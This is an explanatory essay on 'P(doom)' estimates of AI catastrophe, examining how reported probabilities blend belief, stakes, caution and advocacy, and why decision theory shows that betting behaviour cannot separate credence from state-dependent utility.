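# Belief, Stakes and Advocacy in Reported Probabilities of AI Catastrophe

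## P(doom) reports and what a number can express

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers and members of the online rationalist community first used the term among themselves. It became more widely known in 2023, when prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about the technology. A P(doom) is hard to interpret because the speaker may be describing a belief, erring on the side of caution, or trying to get listeners to act. The same difficulty arises wherever people put probabilities on things they care about.

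On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes this estimate and reports his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far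 more capable than people.

Hubinger's sentence gives only a minimum, so it fits a belief of 11% as well as one of 60%. It is a personal estimate and not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out. Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* explained that he worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) simplified the estimate to a flat 10% in its headline, and that round number makes a convenient example.

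An estimate of 10% is not unusual among people who state such numbers. Hinton has given 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published that week. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is above 95% in the list compiled by the journalist Amanda Shendruk in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the probability below 0.01% in 2024.

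Some of that spread comes from differences in the event, the time horizon and the assumed conditions. For example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. Time horizons also change when estimates are repeated. Hubinger's "within the next decade" had become "by 2030" in both Shendruk's article and The Irish Times' headline by the end of the month.

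The public argument was mostly about why Hubinger had said it. Axios reported that many people took the post for a communications gaffe and many others for calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). People who call the post a gaffe grant that Hubinger meant it, but think Hubinger should have kept quiet. If the post was marketing, Hubinger chose the number for its effect, and a listener learns little from it about what Hubinger thinks. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* took the researchers at their word and was angrier for it, because they had told the world that they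 were building a weapon they probably could not control, and would carry on.

### Belief, stakes, caution and report

A *credence* is how likely a person takes something to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in extinction is 0.1 finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. A credence need not be based on data. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such forecasts. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). These criticisms of how well founded the credence is may well be right, but they leave open whether the speaker holds it, since a person can sincerely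 hold a credence that is only a hunch.

*Stakes* are how much better or worse one outcome is than another for the person judging. Economists measure them by utility, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are for that person. Take an engineer who designs a smoke alarm and reckons that a missed fire is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the chance of a fire, staying silent has an expected cost of 999p and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p. She should make the alarm sound whenever 999p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1 in 1,000. A siren that goes off at a chance of 1 in 500 is therefore working exactly as she intended, although there is almost certainly no fire. The householder who hears it and thinks "there is probably a fire" has mistaken stakes for credence. (Leaving the house is still the right thing to do.)

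People can be cautious about both known and unknown probabilities, and the price they will pay for insurance can reflect both. Suppose a homeowner faces a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cost her $100,000, so her average loss is $1,000 a year. She has seen a century of flood records and accepts the 1% estimate, but will still pay up to $1,300 for full cover. The $300 above the average loss reflects her *risk attitude*, which is how strongly she avoids gambles with known probabilities. If the same house stood below a new dam, with no records and engineers who disagreed, her best guess might still be 1%, but she would not trust it much and would pay up to $1,800. The additional $500 reflects her *ambiguity attitude*, which is how strongly she avoids gambles with unknown probabilities. The risk of AI extinction is clearly more like the dam example.

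An observer who saw only the second price might divide $1,800 by $100,000 and conclude that she puts the chance of a flood at 1.8%, when her credence is still 1%. The 1.8% is a *decision weight*, the weight an outcome receives in a choice, and here it combines her credence with both kinds of caution. If the house also held irreplaceable family letters, she might pay even more at the same credence, and the result of the division would then reflect some of the stakes too.

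The last term is the *report*, the number a person states. Someone can report the same credence differently to different people. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of living another five years may tell him that his chances are "about even" and later give a colleague the 30%. Coxon alleged something similar about his industry, writing in the post that Axios reproduced that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Open Magazine noted that nobody can verify this independently. If he is right, some public numbers are lower than the speakers' actual credences, which is the reverse of what the fear-marketing theory predicts.

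### Five people who say "10%"

Suppose a journalist asks five researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, and all five answer "10%".

| Speaker | Credence | Where the 10% comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | She states what she believes. |
| Ben | 4% | He thinks it much worse to guess too low than too high, so he raises the number. |
| Chloe | 4%, within a range of 1% to 10% | She gives the top of her range. |
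| Dev | 2% | He wants new laws and expects legislators to ignore 2%. |
| Elif | 20% | She repeats the figure that her senior colleagues usually give. |

The journalist's notes show unanimity. The credences differ by a factor of ten, and the middle one is 4%.

Ben has done what the engineer did with the smoke alarm, and then stated the result as though it were a probability. He is not lying, or does not feel that he is. An engineer does much the same when quoting a bridge's safe load with a margin already taken off, but Ben's listeners, unlike other engineers, do not know about the margin.

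Chloe's answer fits a slightly different question, which is how high the risk could reasonably be. Speakers can swap the questions themselves, and journalists can do it for them. Axios wrote that Elon Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%", whereas Shendruk listed him at 10% to 30%. Axios also observed that inside a laboratory, a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number that way is telling colleagues how little anyone knows, but an outsider will hear a fairly precise estimate.

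Dev uses his number to influence listeners, much like the court astrologer of Louis XI of France in an old story that Harford retells. The king had decided to execute the astrologer and jokingly asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and he lived. Dev's aim is more public-spirited, and his figure suits it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. A speaker with the opposite aim, such as an executive trying to calm investors, could believe 20% and say 10% just as strategically. Finding out how many real speakers resemble Dev requires evidence about their motives, which the number alone doesn't provide.

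Hinton's remarks show why Elif is the hardest to classify. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, a remark that *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces. He explained that he did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that taking in the opinions of everybody he knew gave something like 10% to 20%. Perhaps the lower range is his credence after giving his colleagues' judgement due weight, and the higher figure is only what he would believe if he had nobody to consult. Or perhaps he still believes the risk is above 50% and offers the lower range out of modesty. Elif, as the table describes her, is in the second position, because her colleagues' views have changed the number she reports but not what she believes.

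Repetition can also mislead anyone who collects such numbers. If four people quote Ada's 10%, a reader may count five estimates when only Ada made one. Many such figures are in circulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, set Hubinger's number beside the typical answers of 5% and 10% that machine learning researchers gave to two questions in a 2022 survey. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains on its website that people in Silicon Valley trade P(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

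Of the five, Hubinger's wording ("I personally think") matches Ada's, and he put his name to a number that was bound to embarrass his employer. This favours the plain reading but doesn't prove it, since a cautious man or a campaigner could have written the same words.

### Counting caution twice

The difference between Ada and Ben matters because readers also calculate with these numbers, usually by multiplying the probability by the stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) when he explained why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and a thousandth of that is 8.2 million.

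The method is sound as long as the stakes enter the calculation only once. The speaker reports only a credence, and the reader accounts for how bad extinction would be. Ben's credence is 4%, but he says 10% because extinction would be so bad, and he doesn't tell anyone about the adjustment. A reader who multiplies his 10% by 8.2 billion lives therefore counts the stakes twice. If p is the credence, L the loss and k the factor by which the speaker inflates p out of caution, the reader means to compute p × L but gets k × p × L. For Ben, k is 2.5. If the reader then adds her own safety margin because the stakes are high, as a prudent official might, she counts them a third time.

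The gap between Ben's report and his credence can change a decision. Suppose a safety programme would remove one hundredth of the extinction risk, and a vaccine programme at the same price would save five million lives. Using Ben's report, the safety programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, more than the vaccine programme. Using his credence, it cuts the risk by 0.04 points and saves about 3.3 million, which is fewer. Similarly, a regulator who acts on any risk above 5%, having set the threshold that low because extinction is so terrible, would act on Ben's report but not on his credence.

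A little double counting does no harm when every plausible probability would lead to the same decision. The book argues that even a 5% chance of killing every human being goes "far beyond the threat level" that would justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Somebody who agrees will not care much whether Ben means 4% or 10%, because both call for drastic action. Double counting does matter when AI has to compete with other dangers for money and attention. Harford worries that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics, and comparing those risks with AI is unfair if only the AI number includes an extra margin.

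A reader also can't fix the problem by lowering every P(doom) she hears. If she has learned about Ben and cuts each reported 10% to 4%, she estimates Ben's and Chloe's beliefs correctly but still overestimates Dev's. She now underestimates Ada's belief, which really was 10%, and underestimates Elif's by more than before, because Elif's belief was already higher than the 10% reported.

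## Why choices cannot reveal probability apart from stakes

A listener who distrusts stated numbers about AI might look at what people do instead. Stating a belief carries little risk, but someone who bets money on it, or gives up a job over it, loses something if it is wrong. Economists have long preferred this sort of evidence. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls this the betting approach and says it appeals because it looks for the beliefs on which a person is ready to act.

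However, a choice depends on both credence and stakes, so even a complete record of someone's choices can fit many different credences. Economists say that a kind of data *identifies* a quantity if enough of it would determine the quantity uniquely. Choices identify credences only under an assumption about stakes, and that assumption is plainly false for human extinction.

### How a bet becomes a probability

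In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability as a price. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 30 cents, her probability of rain is 0.3. Prices that break the rules of probability expose her to a certain loss. If she also values a ticket on no rain at 80 cents, a dealer can sell her both tickets for $1.10, and she will lose 10 cents whether or not it rains, because exactly one ticket will pay $1. The method suits only people who are neutral about risk, because it treats every dollar as equally valuable.

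In an essay published in 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure value and belief together. He started from a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads, which he called "ethically neutral". Suppose she prefers a piano to a bicycle but is indifferent between "piano if heads, bicycle if tails" and the reverse. She must then think heads and tails equally likely. Any prize she values equally with this gamble lies exactly halfway in value between the bicycle and the piano, and further tosses fill in the rest of the scale. If she is indifferent between a prize three tenths of the way up that scale and "piano if it rains, bicycle if it doesn't", her probability of rain is 0.3.

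That last step assumes that both prizes are worth as much to her in wet weather as in dry. This is reasonable for a piano but not for a bicycle. If she enjoys the bicycle more on dry days, the gamble that gives it to her only on dry days becomes more attractive, and Ramsey's formula overstates how likely she thinks rain is.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the approach its standard form. Savage described a decision in terms of *states* (ways the world could turn out), *consequences* (what the person gets) and *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. He then listed postulates for consistent preferences among acts. By his *representation theorem*, anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had a utility for each consequence and a single probability for each event, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities come from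 comparing bets. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if the home football team wins, she thinks rain is more likely than a home win.

Savage's third postulate requires a person who prefers one prize to another to keep that preference in every event she considers possible, which rules out anyone who prefers an umbrella in the rain and sunglasses in the sun. His fourth requires that the event she would rather bet on stay the same when the prize changes, for example from $100 to $9. These postulates don't guarantee that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. A dollar might do her half as much good in the rain as in dry weather, and she would still want more dollars in any weather and bet on the same event at any stake. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, called equal worth a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply. When a prize's worth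 varies with the state, utility is *state-dependent*, and the probability in Savage's theorem need not be the person's credence.

### The rescaling argument

The proof takes only a few lines. Write p(s) for a person's credence in state s, f(s) for what act f gives her in that state, and uₛ for the utility she gets from prizes there. She ranks acts by

U(f) = Σ p(s) × uₛ(f(s)),

where Σ means adding up over all the states. Take any other probabilities q that give a positive chance to the same states as p, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s) to get new utilities vₛ. Someone with credences q and utilities vₛ ranks acts by

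Σ q(s) × vₛ(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × uₛ(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × uₛ(f(s)) = U(f).

The q(s) cancels, so the two people give every act the same score. They therefore agree on every choice among such acts, and no experiment using those choices could tell them apart. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls this the identification problem and traces it to 1961 work by the economist Jacques Drèze.

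Suppose that Ann and Ben (not the Ben among the journalist's five researchers) are considering a ticket that pays $1 if doom comes. Both take doom to mean a catastrophe that leaves some survivors and some use for money. Ann's credence in doom is 20%, but she expects a dollar to do her only a tenth as much good after doom as it would without it. Ben's credence is 1 in 41, or about 2.44%, and he expects a dollar to do him the same good either way. Both would pay for the ticket from savings that doom would not wipe out.

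If the price is c dollars, Ann is better off by 1 − c dollars if doom comes and worse off by c dollars if it doesn't. She breaks even when

0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − c) = 0.8 × c,

which gives c = 0.02/0.82, or about 2.44 cents. Ben breaks even when 1/41 × (1 − c) = 40/41 × c, which also gives 2.44 cents. They agree on every other bet about doom as well. Multiplying credence by the value of a dollar gives Ann 0.02 for doom and 0.8 for no doom, a ratio of 1 to 40, and Ben's 1/41 and 40/41 have the same ratio. An observer who assumed that a dollar is always worth a dollar would be right about Ben and would underestimate Ann's credence by a factor of eight.

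Plenty of other people would pay the same price.

| Value of a dollar after doom, compared with an ordinary dollar | Credence in doom of someone who would pay 2.44 cents |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.25% |
| The same | 2.4% |
| A tenth | 20% |
| A hundredth | 71% |
| A thousandth | 96% |

The person in the top row expects to badly need cash for food and shelter. The person in the bottom row is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

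Tsakas gives an even more extreme example. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. On the usual assumption that money is worth the same to her either way, she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But her indifference fits a 10% chance equally well if money is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers.

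How terrible a person thinks doom is overall does not affect these bets. If Ben came to think doom was a thousand times worse than before, but still expected a dollar to be just as useful afterwards, he would still pay 2.44 cents. Algebraically, this adds a constant to all the utilities in one state, which changes the score of every act by the same amount. The bets misstate a person's probability only when the prize's value depends on whether the event happens.

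### When money is worthless

Extinction takes Ann's situation to its limit. If v is the value of a dollar after doom and p is her credence, her price is pv/(pv + 1 − p). As v falls towards zero the price falls to zero too, whether p is 1% or 90%. Bets against doom are no better. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth the full dollar to her at any credence short of certainty, because she loses the price only in a world where she could not have spent it. So if people can use the money only after the outcome is known, and nobody can use it after extinction, their bets reveal nothing about how likely they think extinction is. (Some people have tried to get round this by paying the pessimist in advance.)

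Savage's procedure can assign a probability of zero to an event that a person thinks likely. When she is indifferent between all the prizes she could get if an event happens, Savage calls the event *null* and gives it a probability of zero. Baccelli points out that this fails to distinguish two attitudes. She may be sure that the event won't happen, or she may think it quite possible and not care what she receives if it does. His example is an election expert who believes that a certain candidate will win and considers this such a disaster for her country that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Savage's procedure would conclude from her bets that the candidate has no chance. It would also give a P(doom) of zero to everyone who thinks money is useless after extinction, including Yudkowsky.

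Choices that aren't bets raise the same difficulty. A sceptic might check whether worried AI researchers still pay into their pensions. If a researcher expects each dollar she saves to be worth three times as much to her in old age as it is now, she should keep saving unless she thinks doom before then is more than 67% likely. A colleague who expects it to be worth only 1.05 times as much should stop if she puts the risk at 5%. Pension contributions therefore reveal little about a researcher's P(doom) unless we also know how much she expects the savings to be worth to her in old age.

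### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The mathematician Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a private letter, published in a volume of Drèze's essays as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith thinks her chances are even. Someone lets him choose between winning $100 if she lives and winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads. He will probably bet on his wife, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Savage would have to conclude from this choice that Mr Smith considers her survival more likely than heads.

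In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. If she inferred his opinion from his bets, she would overestimate how safe he thinks the operation is. A government that consults AI researchers about extinction is in much the same position as Mrs Smith, because it wants to know what the experts believe, not what their winnings would be worth to them.

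Savage answered by describing the consequences more fully. Mr Smith wins either "$100 and my wife is alive" or "$100 and my wife is dead", and these can have different utilities. This preserves the theorem but requires some very strange choices. Savage's framework includes acts that deliver any consequence in any state, so Mr Smith must now rank an act that gives him "$100 and my wife is alive" in the state where she has died. The equivalent for AI would be a prize of $100 and a living humanity, payable after humanity is extinct. Baccelli also objects that the new description rules out state-dependent utility, which insurance economists use routinely, for example when the value of money depends on health. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but told Aumann, in a line Tsakas quotes, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

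An observer can at least detect some kinds of state-dependence from choices. Baccelli imagines Mr Smith reacting to his wife's death in four ways, two of which break Savage's postulates. In one, he becomes cautious: his utility equals the amount of money he has if his wife is alive, but the square root of that amount if she dies. Suppose she has an even chance of surviving the operation, and he is offered two tickets. Ticket A pays if she lives and he also draws the one winning card out of five, a chance of 10%. Ticket B pays if she dies, a chance of 50%. With a prize of $100, A is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and B is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he takes A. With a prize of $9, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1.5, so he takes B. These choices contradict each other if read as judgements of likelihood, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. An observer could also detect an ascetic Mr Smith,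 who would prefer less money to more after her death, because he would rather hold a ticket on something impossible than a ticket on her dying.

The other two reactions break none of the postulates. A devastated Mr Smith would care about nothing after his wife's death, so Savage's procedure puts his probability of her dying at zero. A downhearted Mr Smith would go on with his life but enjoy each dollar half as much. If he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, the procedure gives a one-third probability that she will die. As in Ann's case, his choices are consistent, and an observer cannot tell from their consistency whether the probability is right.

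Choosing a better prize does not solve the observer's problem either. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed why in their 1990 paper *State-Dependent Utilities*, with a currency example simplified here. A trader gives the government an even chance of winning an election. A dollar will buy 100 yen if it wins and 150 yen if it loses, and she values dollars equally in both cases. She will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the government wins. But she will pay up to 600 yen for a ticket that pays 1,000 yen if it wins, because each yen is worth more then. An observer who assumes the dollar's value to her is stable will put her probability at 50%, while one who assumes this of the yen will put it at 60%. Both sets of choices satisfy Savage's postulates. The observer must already know how her values vary with the election to know that the dollar is the right currency.

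Laboratory experiments have the same problem as markets. An experimenter can ask people to state a probability and pay them according to its accuracy, but picking a number is still picking a bet, because each number brings one payment if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Karni and Safra (1995) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, cites them for the point that no such payment scheme recovers beliefs without further assumptions about utility, and adds that nearly all the standard methods, from scoring rules to auctions, have this problem. If an experimenter penalised Ann for the square of her error, and she received the money whether or not doom occurred, her best answer would be 2.44%, which isn't the probability she holds.

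### People who make mistakes

The people considered so far pursue their own aims competently. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer can learn about people who also make mistakes. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), comes from AI research, where engineers would like machines to work out what people want by watching them. They split a person into a *reward function*, which specifies what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. The observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions. For example, a chess player who keeps losing her queen may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

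One would naturally reply that the simplest explanation is the best. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't settle the matter, if one measures it by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. They compared some absurd explanations:

- The person is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do precisely what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the behaviour regardless.
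- She is perfectly *anti*-rational, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

Each of these requires little more than a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The sensible explanation, in which people have recognisably human aims and make recognisably human mistakes, contains more information and is probably longer, so a preference for short programs would not select it. The observer has to add assumptions about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

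These results weaken the argument that researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and keep working at AI companies cannot really believe it. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, yet both described the danger as real. Someone who stays might believe the 10% figure but think the work lowers the risk, care mostly about the next few years, or fail to act on the belief, like a smoker who accepts the statistics on lung cancer. Researchers may also be able to change the outcome, unlike people who bet on the weather. Baccelli compares this to asking an archer to bet on his own shot, since an archer who stands to win $100 by missing can miss on purpose.

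Conduct is still some evidence of belief, because observers already know a good deal about people, including that nearly everyone wants to stay alive and wants their children to. Given that knowledge, a resignation that costs someone a lot of money makes it more likely that he is seriously worried. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what behaviour can establish without such knowledge. When observers have it, how much they can learn from behaviour depends on how well they have guessed the person's values.

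### Beliefs outside the betting market

A probability inferred from someone's choices can predict her other choices without matching what she believes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) recounts an early view among theorists that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are a convenient normalisation, and that this mismatch does no harm because the predicted choices are the same. That is true for a dealer selling tickets to Ann, who can predict every bet she makes by taking her credence to be 2.44%. But a regulator who used that figure would be relying on Ann's view of what money is worth after an apocalypse as well as her view of AI. Tsakas makes the same point with an investor who asks a property expert about house prices to decide what to buy herself, not to predict the expert's purchases.

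The rescaling argument also has limits. It assumes that people rank acts by a sum of probability times utility, and some theories of choice without that form avoid the problem, though others do not. Rescaling never turns a positive credence into zero, so anyone who pays even a cent for a ticket on doom must think doom possible. For many events, it is also harmless to assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens. Most people value a dollar the same whoever wins a chess tournament, so their bets on it can reveal their credences quite well. Economists have proposed extra kinds of evidence for the harder cases.

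The theorems concern what an observer can infer from choices. They don't show that beliefs are unreal or that sincere speech is uninformative. Ann and Ben make the same choices by construction, but the example only makes sense because they believe different things. Baccelli contrasts the betting approach with the direct one of asking people what they believe. If someone asks Ann and Ben how likely doom is, with no money involved, and both answer sincerely, Ann will say 20% and Ben about 2.4%.

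## What extra evidence would separate belief from stakes

Ann thinks doom is 20% likely and Ben thinks it is about 2.4% likely, but they pay the same price for every ticket on it because Ann expects a dollar to do her only a tenth as much good after doom. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence that depends differently on credence and on the value of money. Economists have proposed several kinds since Drèze's work of 1961. Most of them would work for Ann and Ben because both expect doom to leave survivors and some use for money, but extinction would leave neither.

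### A switch that halves the risk

Drèze proposed studying people who can change the probability of the event. Suppose Ann and Ben will each receive a prize if doom doesn't come, and each has a switch that would halve the chance of doom. An economist asks each of them how much he would have to add to the prize before they agreed to leave the switch alone. Their answers will partly reflect how much they dread doom, so he looks only at how the answers change as the prize grows.

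If Ann leaves the switch alone, her chance of collecting is 80% instead of 90%. An 80% chance of $112.50 is worth the same to her as a 90% chance of $100, so each extra $100 in the prize adds $12.50 to the amount she demands to leave it alone. Ben's chance of collecting falls only from 98.8% to 97.6%, so each extra $100 adds $1.25 to his demand. For someone with credence p in doom, the demand grows by (p/2)/(1 − p) dollars per dollar of prize. The value of money after doom doesn't affect the demand, because all these dollars are paid only if doom doesn't happen. The economist can work out that the switch halves the risk from what Ann pays for tickets on doom with the switch on and off.

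Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version. Rescaling fails because a single adjustment to the person's utilities would have to fit several sets of probabilities at once. If she can bring about enough different sets (two, when the only outcomes are doom and no doom), only one account of her credences fits her choices. The proof assumes that influencing the event is equally burdensome to her however she does it, and that the value of a dollar to her in a given state doesn't depend on which act she chose. Baccelli admits that the second assumption, though weaker than the one it replaces, is of much the same kind.

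Baccelli disagrees with theorists who had concluded that beliefs can be identified only when people have this sort of influence, because people who dislike unknown probabilities can behave as though the odds changed from one bet to the next. In one standard model, such a person has a range of probabilities, say 1% to 10% for doom, and judges every bet by the least favourable one. She values a bet on doom as if the probability of doom were 1%, and a bet against doom as if it were 10%. These two sets of odds serve the same purpose as Ann's switch, so her choices can reveal the whole range. But the range may reflect her caution as well as her belief.

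AI researchers have more influence than most people over the event they are forecasting, but their choice of job is a poor substitute for the switch. An observer would have to know how much a researcher thinks her work lowers the risk, and separate that from salary, curiosity and loyalty to colleagues. Even with a real switch, the economist would have nothing to measure if someone refused every sum offered to leave it alone.

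### Imaginary probabilities

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) added choices that people make under a hypothetical probability. Suppose an interviewer asks Ann and Ben to assume that the chance of doom is exactly 50%, and to say how much they would need to win after doom to match winning $1 without it. Ann says $10, and Ben says $1. Because the question fixes the probability, their answers show only what a dollar is worth to them after doom. Combined with the 2.44 cents that both actually pay for a ticket, these answers imply a credence of 20% for Ann and 2.4% for Ben. The theory needs a consistency axiom to combine the hypothetical and actual choices, because Ann's tastes must be the same under the hypothetical probability as under her own.

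*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that this scheme has a gap, because the theorist has to pick an imaginary probability and a different pick might have led to a different credence. The paper found that a related theory, which goes back to Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), does guarantee a unique answer. In that theory, people rank lotteries whose outcomes specify both the state of the world and the prize, such as "doom and $10".

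The economist could already ask AI researchers such questions in a survey. But nobody can pay them according to an imaginary probability, so he must take their word for what they would choose. If he trusts their word, he might as well ask them directly how likely doom is. The indirect questions could still be useful with a campaigner like Dev, who has an obvious reason to inflate his P(doom) but no obvious reason to lie about what he would do with $10 after an apocalypse.

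### Hundreds of patients

News changes people's credences but usually not their tastes. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, showed that an observer who sees enough repeated choices can use this difference to recover both.

A hypothetical doctor bets on whether each new patient has a certain infection. She likes her patients, so a dollar is worth only a third as much to her if the patient is ill. Before any test, she pays 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is ill. After a test, she pays 57 cents for the same ticket on half of the patients and 8 cents on the other half. These prices can't all be her credences. A consistent person's credence before a test equals the average of the credences she expects to have after it, and the average of 57 and 8 is about 32, not 25. The credences behind the prices average correctly only if a dollar is worth a third as much to her when the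 patient is ill. They are then 50% before the test and either 80% or 20% after it.

Lu's result requires choices under two levels of information, or only one if the observer knows how reliable the information is. It suits job hiring, loan approvals and medical advice, where the same person makes the same sort of decision repeatedly. Superintelligence will arrive only once, and Tsakas points out that nobody can collect this kind of data about a one-off event.

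### Which way a report leans

Often it would be enough to know whether a stated probability is too high or too low. Tsakas has a test for this that adds a single question to an ordinary experiment. Suppose an experimenter asks a Democrat how likely her candidate is to win an election, and rewards accuracy with a better chance of a $10,000 prize. If her credence is 50% but the money would be worth twice as much to her after a victory, she does best to report 67%. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses:

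- On heads she wins $10,000 and the experimenter gives $10,000 to the campaign. On tails neither happens.
- On heads she wins $10,000. On tails the campaign gets $10,000.

Both tosses give the campaign the same chance of a donation, so her choice has no effect on the election. They differ only in whether she wins money when her candidate's prospects are better or when they are worse. If she takes the first toss, she must value money more if her candidate wins, and the same preference will have pushed up her report. If she takes the second, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was accurate. The experimenter needs to know that a donation helps the candidate, but not by how much.

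For doom, the donation could go to AI safety research. Ann would want her winnings to come with the donation, because money is worth more to her if doom doesn't happen. The experimenter would then learn that her reported probability of doom was too low. Ben would be indifferent. The test would mislead if the donation mattered to Ann for another reason, such as paying her salary.

### Betting on something else

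Tsakas recovers the number itself by asking about a *proxy*, something connected with the event that the person doesn't care about once she knows how the event turned out. His example is the woman whose husband is paralysed, and whose insurance choices made it look as if she thought his recovery was 90% likely. Suppose her husband joins a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a promising drug or a placebo. She knows the odds but not which he received. The experimenter pays her for accuracy and asks how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he stays paralysed. She says 80% if he recovers and 40% if he stays paralysed.

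Let r be her probability, given the trial, that he recovers. Her two answers must average out to the known 50%, so

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. Her probabilities for the four possible combinations follow.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

A placebo doesn't change his prospects, so the bottom row shows what she believed before the trial. She gives him 5 chances in 50, or 10%.

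The method works because each question holds the husband's health fixed. Money may be worth far more to his wife if he recovers, but in that case it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo, so she has no reason to slant her answer. Tsakas still has to assume that she doesn't care about the treatment for its own sake, that she thinks a placebo changes nothing, and that she accepts the 50%. He can't confirm any of these from her choices. He compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Here, the implausible assumption is that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers or is paralysed, and the replacement is that she doesn't care which pill he took.

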